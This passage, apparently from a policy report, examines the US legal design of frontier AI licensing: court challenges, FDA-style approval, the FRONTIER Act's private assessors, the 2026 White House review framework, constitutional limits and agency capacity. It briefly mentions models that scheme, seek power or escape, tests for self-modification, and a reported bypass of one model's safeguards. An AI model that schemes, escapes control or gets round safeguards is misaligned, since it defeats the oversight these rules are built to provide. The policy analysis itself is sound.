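A developer that has to test its models can easily show that the rule affects it. Other companies may be able to sue too. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged EPA's approval of California's emission rules for cars. A lower court dismissed the case because the producers hadn't shown that carmakers would build more gasoline cars without the rules, but the Supreme Court reversed, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. A chip maker that expected the rule to reduce its sales could make a similar argument. Someone who only fears an AI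 catastrophe would have much more trouble suing, because courts don't hear complaints that everyone shares equally.

Plaintiffs generally have six years to challenge a federal rule. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six years start when the rule first harms that plaintiff, which in effect extends the deadline, as Cooley PubCo notes. The plaintiff was a truck stop that opened in 2018 and wanted to challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. By the same reasoning, a startup founded in 2035 could challenge an AI rule from 2029.

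Congress can prevent this by setting a shorter deadline for challenges in the AI statute, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which allows 60 days. Developers would then know sooner whether the rule was safe from challenge, but a startup founded after the deadline would have to obey a rule it never had a chance to contest. A fair compromise would let newcomers petition the department to change the rule and sue if it refused.

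### Suspending the rule or canceling it

A lawsuit can take years, so the developer would probably ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Under the test in *Ohio v. EPA*, judges consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a suspension, whether a suspension would harm others, and what the public interest requires. The developer would point to compliance costs it could never recover from the government, and the department would point to the danger from untested models. In *Ohio* the Court found both sides' claims of harm strong, so it based its decision on which side was likely to win. A judge could suspend a badly explained AI rule for the same reason, and the suspension could last for most of the rule's useful life.

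If the developer wins, the court normally cancels the rule (called vacatur), and the department has to start again. Judges sometimes leave a rule in force while the agency repairs it, depending on how serious the error is and how much disruption canceling the rule would cause. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this practice, but Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, writes that the railway decision could be read as an implicit endorsement. Leaving the rule in force would suit a case where the department had failed to answer the comment about cheaper computing, because it could write a proper answer while developers kept testing.

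Whether a court can still cancel a rule for everyone is less certain. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who aren't part of the lawsuit. It left open whether the same limit applies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Several lower courts have since refused to apply the limit to the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) describes one such ruling, which also covers temporary suspensions.

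Opponents of universal vacatur rely on the wording of the Act. *Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act*, a scholarly article, argues that "set aside" means only that a judge must disregard an unlawful rule in the case at hand. Justice Kavanaugh has called the case against vacatur "novel and wrong", and JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition* notes that accepting it would break with decades of practice. On October 14, 2026, the government asked the Supreme Court to settle the question (Supreme Court Report, *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association*, 2026).

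A victory for the government would make little difference to frontier developers. There are so few of them that each could sue separately, and none would want to stay bound by a rule after a court had freed its rivals from it. That victory would matter far more to people who want stricter rules. If a later administration raised the threshold to 10^27 without good reasons, a state might sue to restore the old one. An order covering only the state would be useless, because the state doesn't train models. The state would have to persuade the judge that only restoring the threshold for every developer would protect it.

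## Deciding on individual licenses

Once the precursor rule is in force, officials have to apply it to one company at a time. Suppose Congress also requires a license to release any model above the threshold, and the rule bars a license for a model with the precursor. A developer applies for a license for a model that failed five tasks in each round, the minimum that counts as having the precursor. The developer might argue that one failure shouldn't count because an employee had approved the change in advance, which the rule allows for. That is a factual dispute about its own model, so the department has to consider the evidence. But the department can refuse to reconsider whether five failures is too strict a limit, because the rule already set that limit.

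The Supreme Court accepted this division in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The health department had settled by rule what jobs exist for people of a given age, education and physical ability. A woman who had lost her claim for disability benefits wanted the department to identify particular jobs she could do. The Court held that the department needn't argue the same general point in every case, as long as each claimant could present evidence about her own situation.

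### What the Administrative Procedure Act requires

The Act requires an agency to decide a license application "within a reasonable time" (section 558) and to promptly tell a rejected applicant why (section 555). A developer can ask a court to order a decision that the agency has "unreasonably delayed". But judges give agencies a lot of leeway in managing their workload, and a frontier model may be out of date before the court rules.

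A company that already holds a license has more protection. Before suspending or revoking it, an agency must give the company written notice of the facts behind the action and a chance to show compliance or fix the problem. The agency can skip both steps if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. It could therefore act within hours to stop an escaping model, but it would struggle to justify acting that quickly over a late quarterly report.

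Section 554 requires a trial-like hearing only when another statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". An independent official then hears witnesses, the parties can usually cross-examine them, and the decision must rest on the record. The Act relaxes some of these requirements for first-time applications, letting the agency take evidence in writing.

When a statute requires only a "hearing," it is unclear whether the hearing must be formal. In 1978 the federal appeals court in Boston presumed that it must, in a dispute over a nuclear plant's discharge permit. In 2006 the court dropped that presumption and deferred to EPA's reading under *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court has since overruled. Congress should therefore specify the procedure. Written evidence would suit most first applications, which depend on test results, but a revocation should involve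 live witnesses if it depends on whether executives hid something.

### Who has to prove what, and what happens when the agency is late

New drugs are the best-known example of approval regulation. Under the 1938 drug law, a company's application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a drug now stays off the market until the company proves that it is safe and effective and the FDA approves it. But drug trials on people can generally start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

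AI companies disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes a mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

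| Design | Who has to prove the case | If the agency is late | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required | The developer | The model waits | New drugs since 1962 |
| Release after a deadline | The agency, if it objects | The developer may release | Drug trials on people |
| Test without a veto | Nobody | The developer may release | OpenAI's plan |
| Report only, with an emergency stop | The government, if it wants to stop a model | No effect on release | FRONTIER Act |

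Suppose developers submit 50 models a year, five of them dangerous, and the agency can review only 20, which it picks at random. If models need approval before release, 30 must wait, of which 27 are harmless on average. If models can be released once a deadline passes, those 30 go out unreviewed, including three dangerous ones on average. Khan likewise notes that the force of OpenAI's plan would depend on CAISI's capacity. Under either rule, the agency would do better if it reviewed the most worrying models first.

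Deadlines can also distort completed reviews. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed the data.

Carpenter has also examined whether drug-style approval suits AI, in a 2024 paper with Carson Ezell. They define approval regulation as a license that depends at least partly on required experiments, which gives a company a strong reason to produce evidence it might otherwise avoid. But they find that this approach fits AI poorly in several ways. Customers can retrain a model or combine it with other software, whereas a pill's chemical formula is fixed. Drug trials measure fairly well-understood harms to patients, but nobody knows the probability of the worst AI harms, which could also spread to people who never used the model. The paper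 concludes that regulators should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

Cole Salvador's proposal from the same month addresses some of these problems by requiring one approval before a very large training run and another before release. Salvador concedes that reliable experiments and standards for release are still major challenges. Mark and Scher later argued that contact with regulators at every stage would leave fewer surprises after approval. They also write that an AI scheme would "necessarily" have the flexibility earlier ones lacked, but it would have that flexibility only if Congress designed it in.

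Carpenter and Ezell's doubts apply most strongly to a single, permanent approval. A license that covers specified uses and lapses after major retraining would partly answer the objection that products change. It wouldn't improve the tests, though. So for now, the safest default when the agency misses a deadline is probably to allow the release of a model that passed its first test and hold one that failed until the agency decides.

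### Private assessors

The FRONTIER Act would license the assessors of AI models instead of the models. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization." The under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these organizations after finding that they were independent of the industry and that their methods were adequate.

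An assessor would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance and precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough precaution for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Engineers can estimate how often a model helps with a weapon, but deciding how much medical progress justifies that risk is a political judgment. Under the bill, a private firm would make that judgment first.

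The assessor would report to the under secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor would have another week to judge whether that response was adequate. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The assessor could not stop a release itself, and the bill sets no penalty for a developer that answers every report on time but ignores the advice.

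The main conflict of interest is that developers would choose and pay their assessors. The bill itself bans financial interests between auditors and developers, and payments that depend on the result, for the separate compliance audits that smaller frontier developers also need. It leaves conflicts in the more important safety assessments to the under secretary's rules. An experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests a better method. Factories there had been hiring their own pollution auditors, who often falsely reported that emissions were within the limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

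The bill's other incentives are mixed. An assessor would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But it would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would risk a $10 trillion claim, but a firm that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing.

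The duty to hire an assessor would start no earlier than a year after the under secretary licensed the first assessor with capacity to take on a client. An administration that disliked the scheme could keep the duty from ever starting by not licensing any assessors.

The Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which producers only proposed prices and a federal commission decided. FRONTIER's assessors would be well within that limit because they only report and advise. If Congress amended the bill to require an assessor's certificate before a model could go on sale, it should let developers appeal a refusal to the under secretary, who would decide afresh.

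### How the government came to control releases in 2026

In 2026, federal officials began deciding when particular models could go on sale, although no statute required a license. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws and kept it from general use. By early May, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Objections from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and others then delayed the executive order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

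Trump's June 2 order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was "covered", show it to officials under confidentiality terms and help them choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order, as published in the Federal Register, criticizes "overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country's lead in AI.

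Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, barring foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Londoño (2026) in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut both models down for everyone. The government can't use export law to license domestic training, but here the controls were enough to take a product off the American market.

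Another company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Londoño says officials gave only verbal evidence for the controls and no expert report, although Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing and received assurances. Anthropic negotiated privately, and by mid-July Fable was back on sale with safeguards that switched to weaker models more often.

OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that officials had to approve customers one by one. On July 8 the administration cleared a general release, according to news reports cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

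Officials finished the framework in early August and went over it with the companies on August 4, but decided not to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open models. Under terms reported in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), developers would hold a model in a secure environment during the 30-day review and limit access even for their own staff. These terms would address risks from a company's internal use of its model, which many proposals overlook.

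On September 9, a coalition asked Trump to release the text of the White House framework, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the text was still secret a day later. The September accord, however, is public, and Mascellino notes that it allows for its measures to be written into law eventually. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals on December 3.

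### Licensing without rules

The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, calls all this a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. It argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. They could secretly let one party's campaign use a new model before an election and refuse the other's.

Londoño reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. He dislikes FDA-style approval because he expects officials to favor friends and punish critics, but he thinks the present arrangement may be worse. A regulator created by Congress would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas now a company that refuses the "voluntary" tests can expect retaliation.

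The administration's best answer is the text of the order, which disclaims authority for mandatory licensing in its section on frontier models and elsewhere preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. The export controls rest on a separate statute, so they do not legally contradict the order, although the center calls them a stark contradiction. The center's point about their practical effect is much stronger, because officials took one company's models off the market and two weeks later a competitor delayed its own launch at their request.

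The evidence for retaliation is weaker. Officials also held back OpenAI's model, and they lifted the controls on Fable within weeks. The center concedes that another administration might legitimately have done the same. Suspicion is still reasonable, because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and had tried to label it a supply chain risk. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was based on security or retaliation.

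The Administrative Procedure Act would have helped only a little. It defines a license to include any "form of permission", which fits the clearance for GPT-5.6 quite well. But Congress exempted export controls from the Act's licensing and review sections, and OpenAI had agreed to a request, so neither company had an obvious order to challenge under the Act.

FRONTIER would replace some of this discretion with a formal emergency power. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The secretary would then have 30 more days to decide, and would bear the burden of showing "adequate evidence". The first order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and a court could review it.

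However, courts could hear only constitutional claims until there was a final order. A secretary could suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence to a judge. For a model that brings in $1.2 billion a year, the suspension would cost about $148 million in revenue. Congress should let a court review the first order too, even if the order stays in force during the review.

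The bill also makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped the June controls, because officials could have said they were worried about something outside FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk, such as foreign spying.

### Licenses and free speech

A requirement to get permission before speaking is a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than punishing speech afterward. Mark and Scher accept that release approvals might count as prior restraints. They list four safeguards that courts look for: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify refusal.

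If releasing a model is protected speech, an unlimited wait for approval would violate the second safeguard, and the drug model, in which the company has to prove its case, would conflict with the last. Mark and Scher reply that a content-neutral scheme, one that doesn't single out particular topics or views, doesn't need these safeguards, and that tests for scheming or power-seeking concern conduct more than speech. Their reply is fairly convincing for a test of whether a model deletes its activity log, but less so for a test of whether it explains how to make a pathogen, because the examiner has to read the answer and object to its content.

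The government would need a compelling interest and a narrow rule to pass such a test. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods such as using international law. The government didn't have to prove that the training would lead to a particular attack. This precedent helps the government's case on weapons risks, where the danger is easier to show, but a judge may find a forecast of AI takeover too speculative.

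The secret framework would be harder to defend than a licensing statute because its standards aren't public. Informal pressure can also violate the First Amendment. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the group because of its views. A developer could bring a similar claim if officials demanded changes to a model's political answers. But it would have to prove the threat, and the government it was suing could still block its next release.

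### Due process and juries

The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the federal government takes someone's property. A company that holds a license usually has a property interest in it. A first-time applicant may have no such interest if officials can refuse for any reason, but it probably has one if the statute requires officials to license everyone who meets the criteria. Mark and Scher sensibly advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

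Courts decide how much procedure is due using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the company's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra procedure, and the government's interest. In the earlier example of a 90 percent accurate test, half the alarms were false, so a second look would be valuable. The danger may still justify acting before a hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after finding a drug in a horse. The Supreme Court accepted a suspension before any hearing but found the procedure unconstitutional because it didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterward. FRONTIER's 40-day limit from order to decision looks defensible only for a catastrophic risk.

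Fines raise a separate problem. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because the Seventh Amendment entitles the defendant to a jury. That right applied because the penalties were meant to punish and the charge closely resembled a common-law claim. The Court distinguished a 1977 case that allowed agency fines for breaking new workplace safety rules.

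An AI agency could therefore argue that a fine for skipping a required test resembles the workplace case, but a fine for lying about the result looks much more like fraud. FRONTIER avoids this dispute by having the attorney general, or a participating state's attorney general, sue for penalties in court, where a company can ask for a jury to decide whether it broke the law.

An agency can generally suspend or revoke a license without a jury, but it would have to go to court to impose a fine. This could tempt it to suspend a license over a minor offense. The statute should reserve suspension for violations that make a model more dangerous.

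## Whether the agency would have the people and knowledge

To write the precursor rule and decide individual licenses, the Commerce Department would need enough staff, technical knowledge, access to models and computers, legal and economic skill, and independence. Each shortage would do the most damage at a different stage.

| Capacity | Stage most at risk | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
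| Staff | Answering comments, reviewing models | Deadlines pass and serious comments go unanswered |
| Technical knowledge | Drafting the test | The test measures the wrong thing, or companies design it |
| Access to models and computers | Gathering evidence | Officials can only repeat what developers tell them |
| Legal and economic skill | OIRA review, the lawsuit | A court cancels a sensible rule because of a poor explanation |
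| Independence | Final rule, single licenses | Officials bend a result to suit the President or a company |

More money would ease most of these shortages, but it would not make the agency independent.

### What the government has now

CAISI, the natural candidate for the technical work, is tiny. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain gives its AI Security Institute. Officials recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the bills in Congress use the old name.

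The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It calculates that CAISI would have $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. Neither estimate covers writing binding rules, deciding licenses or defending them in court, so a regulator would need more.

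The administration has asked Congress for part of this. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for it, up from $11 million, with 34 new posts. The same budget would cut NIST's total funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), mostly by ending one-time projects that Congress had added. The number of posts in NIST's main research account already fell from 2,675 in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, while the number in its AI program rose from 81 to 93.

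None of the 34 new posts is for a lawyer or an economist. That makes sense for a testing center at NIST, which is not a regulator, but writing a rule takes both lawyers and economists. The department could borrow rule-writers from BIS, which is much larger and received $191 million from Congress in fiscal 2024. But that money has to cover export licensing and enforcement for thousands of products. Because export rules are exempt from notice and comment, BIS's lawyers also have less practice at answering comments and defending a rule's reasoning in court. An agency can also lose its lawyers quickly. The Transportation Department lost more than 100 attorneys, and nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, after President Trump returned to office, according to Global Government Forum's *US transport department ‘to use AI to draft regulations’*.

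Computing power would be easier for the agency to get than the models themselves, security clearances, and classified computers for testing. Khan points out that testing a model takes much less computation than training one, and IFP budgets computing at only 8 percent of staff and overhead costs. IFP reports that CISA, which is responsible for defending critical infrastructure against hackers, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

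CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the replacement resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's head, Arvind Raman, as acting director. Meanwhile, CAISI stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop releasing its findings on frontier models.

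The letter went to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Supporters of closer ties told the Associated Press that they could bring CAISI more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that anyone altered a result. But outsiders can't check unpublished results, and NIST measures CAISI's performance by the number of evaluations it publishes. The target for fiscal 2027 is four without the extra money and eight with it.

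### A year's work for four teams

Suppose the agency has four testing teams and each assessment takes a team eight weeks. Working all 52 weeks of the year, each team completes 6.5 assessments, so the four complete 26. If developers submit 40 models a year, 14 are left over at the end of the first year, and a model submitted then waits about 28 weeks before a team can start on it. After the second year, the backlog is 28 models and the wait is more than a year.

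The total depends heavily on whether a modified model counts as a new one, which FRONTIER would leave to the under secretary. Developers update their models often. Suppose each of the 40 models has two significant updates a year:

| What the agency reviews | Team-weeks of work | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 new models | 320 | 7 |
| 40 new models and 80 updates, all in full | 960 | 19 |
| 40 new models in full, 80 updates in two weeks each | 480 | 10 |

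If the four teams fully reviewed every update, they would end their first year with 94 models waiting instead of 14. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so a team of six costs about $2.1 million. Seven teams would cost $14.7 million, more than CAISI's whole appropriation, and 19 would cost about $40 million.

The sample clause on self-modification needs far fewer people because developers run the first round of tests themselves. If one model in ten has the precursor and the test is 90 percent accurate, about seven of the 40 fail the first round and go to the government for a second. The four teams would then have time for about 19 spot checks of models that passed. The agency would rely on the developers' own results for the other models that passed, so it should keep secret which models it will check until the last moment.

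### Hiring and borrowing experts

NIST has budgeted $143,913 to $169,279 for each new scientist. IFP assumes an average of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and thinks team leaders would need more. AI companies commonly offer experienced researchers several times as much once stock is included.

The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Representative Trahan's office would let CAISI hire critical experts and pay them above the federal pay scale. OpenAI proposes hiring powers like those of the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor factories. Khan replies that these powers make hiring faster but don't close the pay gap. The CHIPS office also had trouble keeping its staff. It grew quickly after Congress created the program in 2022, then lost about a third of its people in March 2025. Managers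 can easily dismiss new federal employees during their probationary period, so a young agency is especially vulnerable to staff cuts when the administration changes.

Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, and many will want to go back. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without bribery, an examiner who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to give that company the benefit of the doubt. Khan considers some movement between companies and government nearly unavoidable and recommends rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff can return to industry. A waiting period would make the job less attractive, so Congress would have to raise pay to compensate.

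The agency could instead borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which allows temporary loans from universities, nonprofits and state governments, but not from companies. IFP considers such loans a stopgap that could not sustain even the minimal version of CAISI. Under the Great American AI Act draft, temporary fellows would have to certify that they won't perform "inherently governmental functions", so a borrowed scientist could help design a test, but a permanent official would have to decide whether a model had passed.

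Aviation shows the danger of a regulator relying on a company's own engineers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorized Boeing employees to approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. After crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, reviewers found that the agency had not properly understood the flight-control software involved. Congress tightened supervision in 2020. A new AI regulator would have much less experience with AI than the FAA's decades with aircraft.

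National laboratories are a better source of help on weapons because they already employ scientists with security clearances and have classified computers. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. The draft Great American AI Act would set up a wider testing program with the laboratories, and CAISI would normally have to pay for their time. Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for such work don't yet exist in a usable form. The laboratories would also be less help with self-modification, because the companies have most of the expertise.

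Developers could influence the agency by designing its tests, even without placing anyone on its staff. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of AI self-improvement with the companies it measures. Khan argues that this influence could outlast any statute, since whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. If developers wrote 80 of the 100 secret tasks in the sample clause, they could favor tasks their models handle well, and they would know most of the answers. CAISI should accept suggestions from companies but write the tasks itself and ask independent researchers to check that they measure the right thing.

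### Fees and advisory boards

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their products, and the agency committed to review deadlines in return. It hired many more reviewers, and approval times fell sharply. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. But the agency negotiates its commitments with the industry every five years, and Carpenter's findings on drugs approved just before a deadline suggest that speed may have reduced safety.

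The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to large developers and private assessors. The industry can afford fees, but only a few companies would owe them. If five developers split $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, and the agency would lose a fifth of that income if one of them left the business or refused to pay during a lawsuit. The FDA collects its fees from hundreds of companies. Congress could reduce the risk by setting the fee in the statute, charging it regardless of how the agency rules, and promising to cover any shortfall.

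Donations are riskier than compulsory fees because a company could stop giving after an unfavorable test. IFP supports a bill to create a nonprofit NIST Foundation, through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and joint projects. Because of that risk, the foundation should not fund the testing or licensing of models.

Committees of outside advisers cost little, and federal law generally requires them to have a balanced membership and open meetings. An agency can ignore their advice, but doing so can be embarrassing. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after its advisers had found the evidence unconvincing. Three advisers resigned in protest, and the manufacturer later discontinued the drug.

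Advisory boards are also vulnerable to politics. In June 2025 the health secretary dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. And a board can give companies more influence. The AI safety board that the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2024 included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. An AI regulator's board should hear from developers but not let them vote.

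### A department, a unit or a commission

The Sanders–Casar bill would create a cabinet department. A secretary for AI could argue with other secretaries as an equal, but a new department takes years to work well. The Department of Homeland Security merged 22 existing agencies in 2003, and GAO put it on a list of high-risk government programs that year. Some of its management problems were still on the list two decades later. An AI department would start with far fewer experienced people than Homeland Security did.

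A unit within Commerce would be quicker to set up because the department already has lawyers, payroll and offices. This option also has the broadest support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved Representative Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, and Kratsios told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The conservative America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also calls for more money for CAISI and protection for its mission "against political turnover".

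The main objection to Commerce is that its job is to promote American business, including AI exports. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress split the two jobs and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Congress used to protect such commissions from the White House by letting the President remove members only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held this protection unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treats issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing in the government's name as executive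 power, which the President must be able to control. An AI commission would do all three. The same day, the Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors, but it relied on the central bank's distinct history, which an AI regulator would not share.

The Court did not decide whether the President can directly fire an official whom a department head appoints. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, so Congress could try to protect that post. But the reasoning in *Slaughter* suggests that such protection might not survive a court challenge.

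The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit a President's control over a commission, such as requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote. If an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to act, the President's party couldn't issue a rule alone. But the President could fire the other two members and leave their seats empty, and the commission would be unable to act. The National Labor Relations Board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed a member.

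These voting rules therefore make abuse harder but also make paralysis more likely. If the commission couldn't act, the statute's rule for missed deadlines would either keep every new model off the market or let them all out unreviewed. Congress would need to give career staff enough power to handle routine applications and emergencies while the commission can't vote.

OIRA review, which now covers commissions too, adds to the President's control. After *Slaughter*, a statutory exemption from the review would do less to limit that control, because the President could still fire a commissioner who ignored an instruction.

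Congress could do more for the agency's independence by requiring disclosure. The statute could make the agency publish its test results by a fixed date, except for dangerous details, and disclose any change that the White House requested. The 1993 executive order on rulemaking already directs agencies to identify changes made at OIRA's suggestion, but a President can revoke an order. A disclosure law would let the public and the courts see when a President had overruled the experts, though it wouldn't prevent a President from doing so.

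### Rules drafted with AI

Agencies have started to use AI to save staff time. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that finds rules to repeal and drafts regulatory documents. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether a commenter supports or opposes a proposal. Ascher and Lewis report that the Environmental Protection Agency plans to sort comments with AI but says people will still supervise the work.

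The Transportation Department has the most ambitious plans. According to ProPublica, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wants to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, and told staff that Google's Gemini should produce a draft rule in 20 minutes. In the 30-month schedule for the precursor rule, a 30-day process would replace 12 months of questions and drafting. But much of that time goes into collecting test results and estimating costs, and a model can't supply data that only the developers have.

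The results so far are modest. In a December 2025 demonstration, Gemini wrote a proposal in minutes but often left out legally required text, according to AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026). The department had reportedly also used AI to draft an aviation rule it hadn't yet published. Skerry quotes Zerzan as saying the department doesn't "even need a very good rule". Its official policy became more cautious in July, when the Department of Transportation (2026) required a qualified employee to review and validate AI results used in final documents.

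In 2025, DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, planned to repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, report that the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-written proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. At that rate, reviewing 20,000 comments would take just over three minutes. The expected wave of repeals had not reached OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, when Ascher and Lewis wrote.

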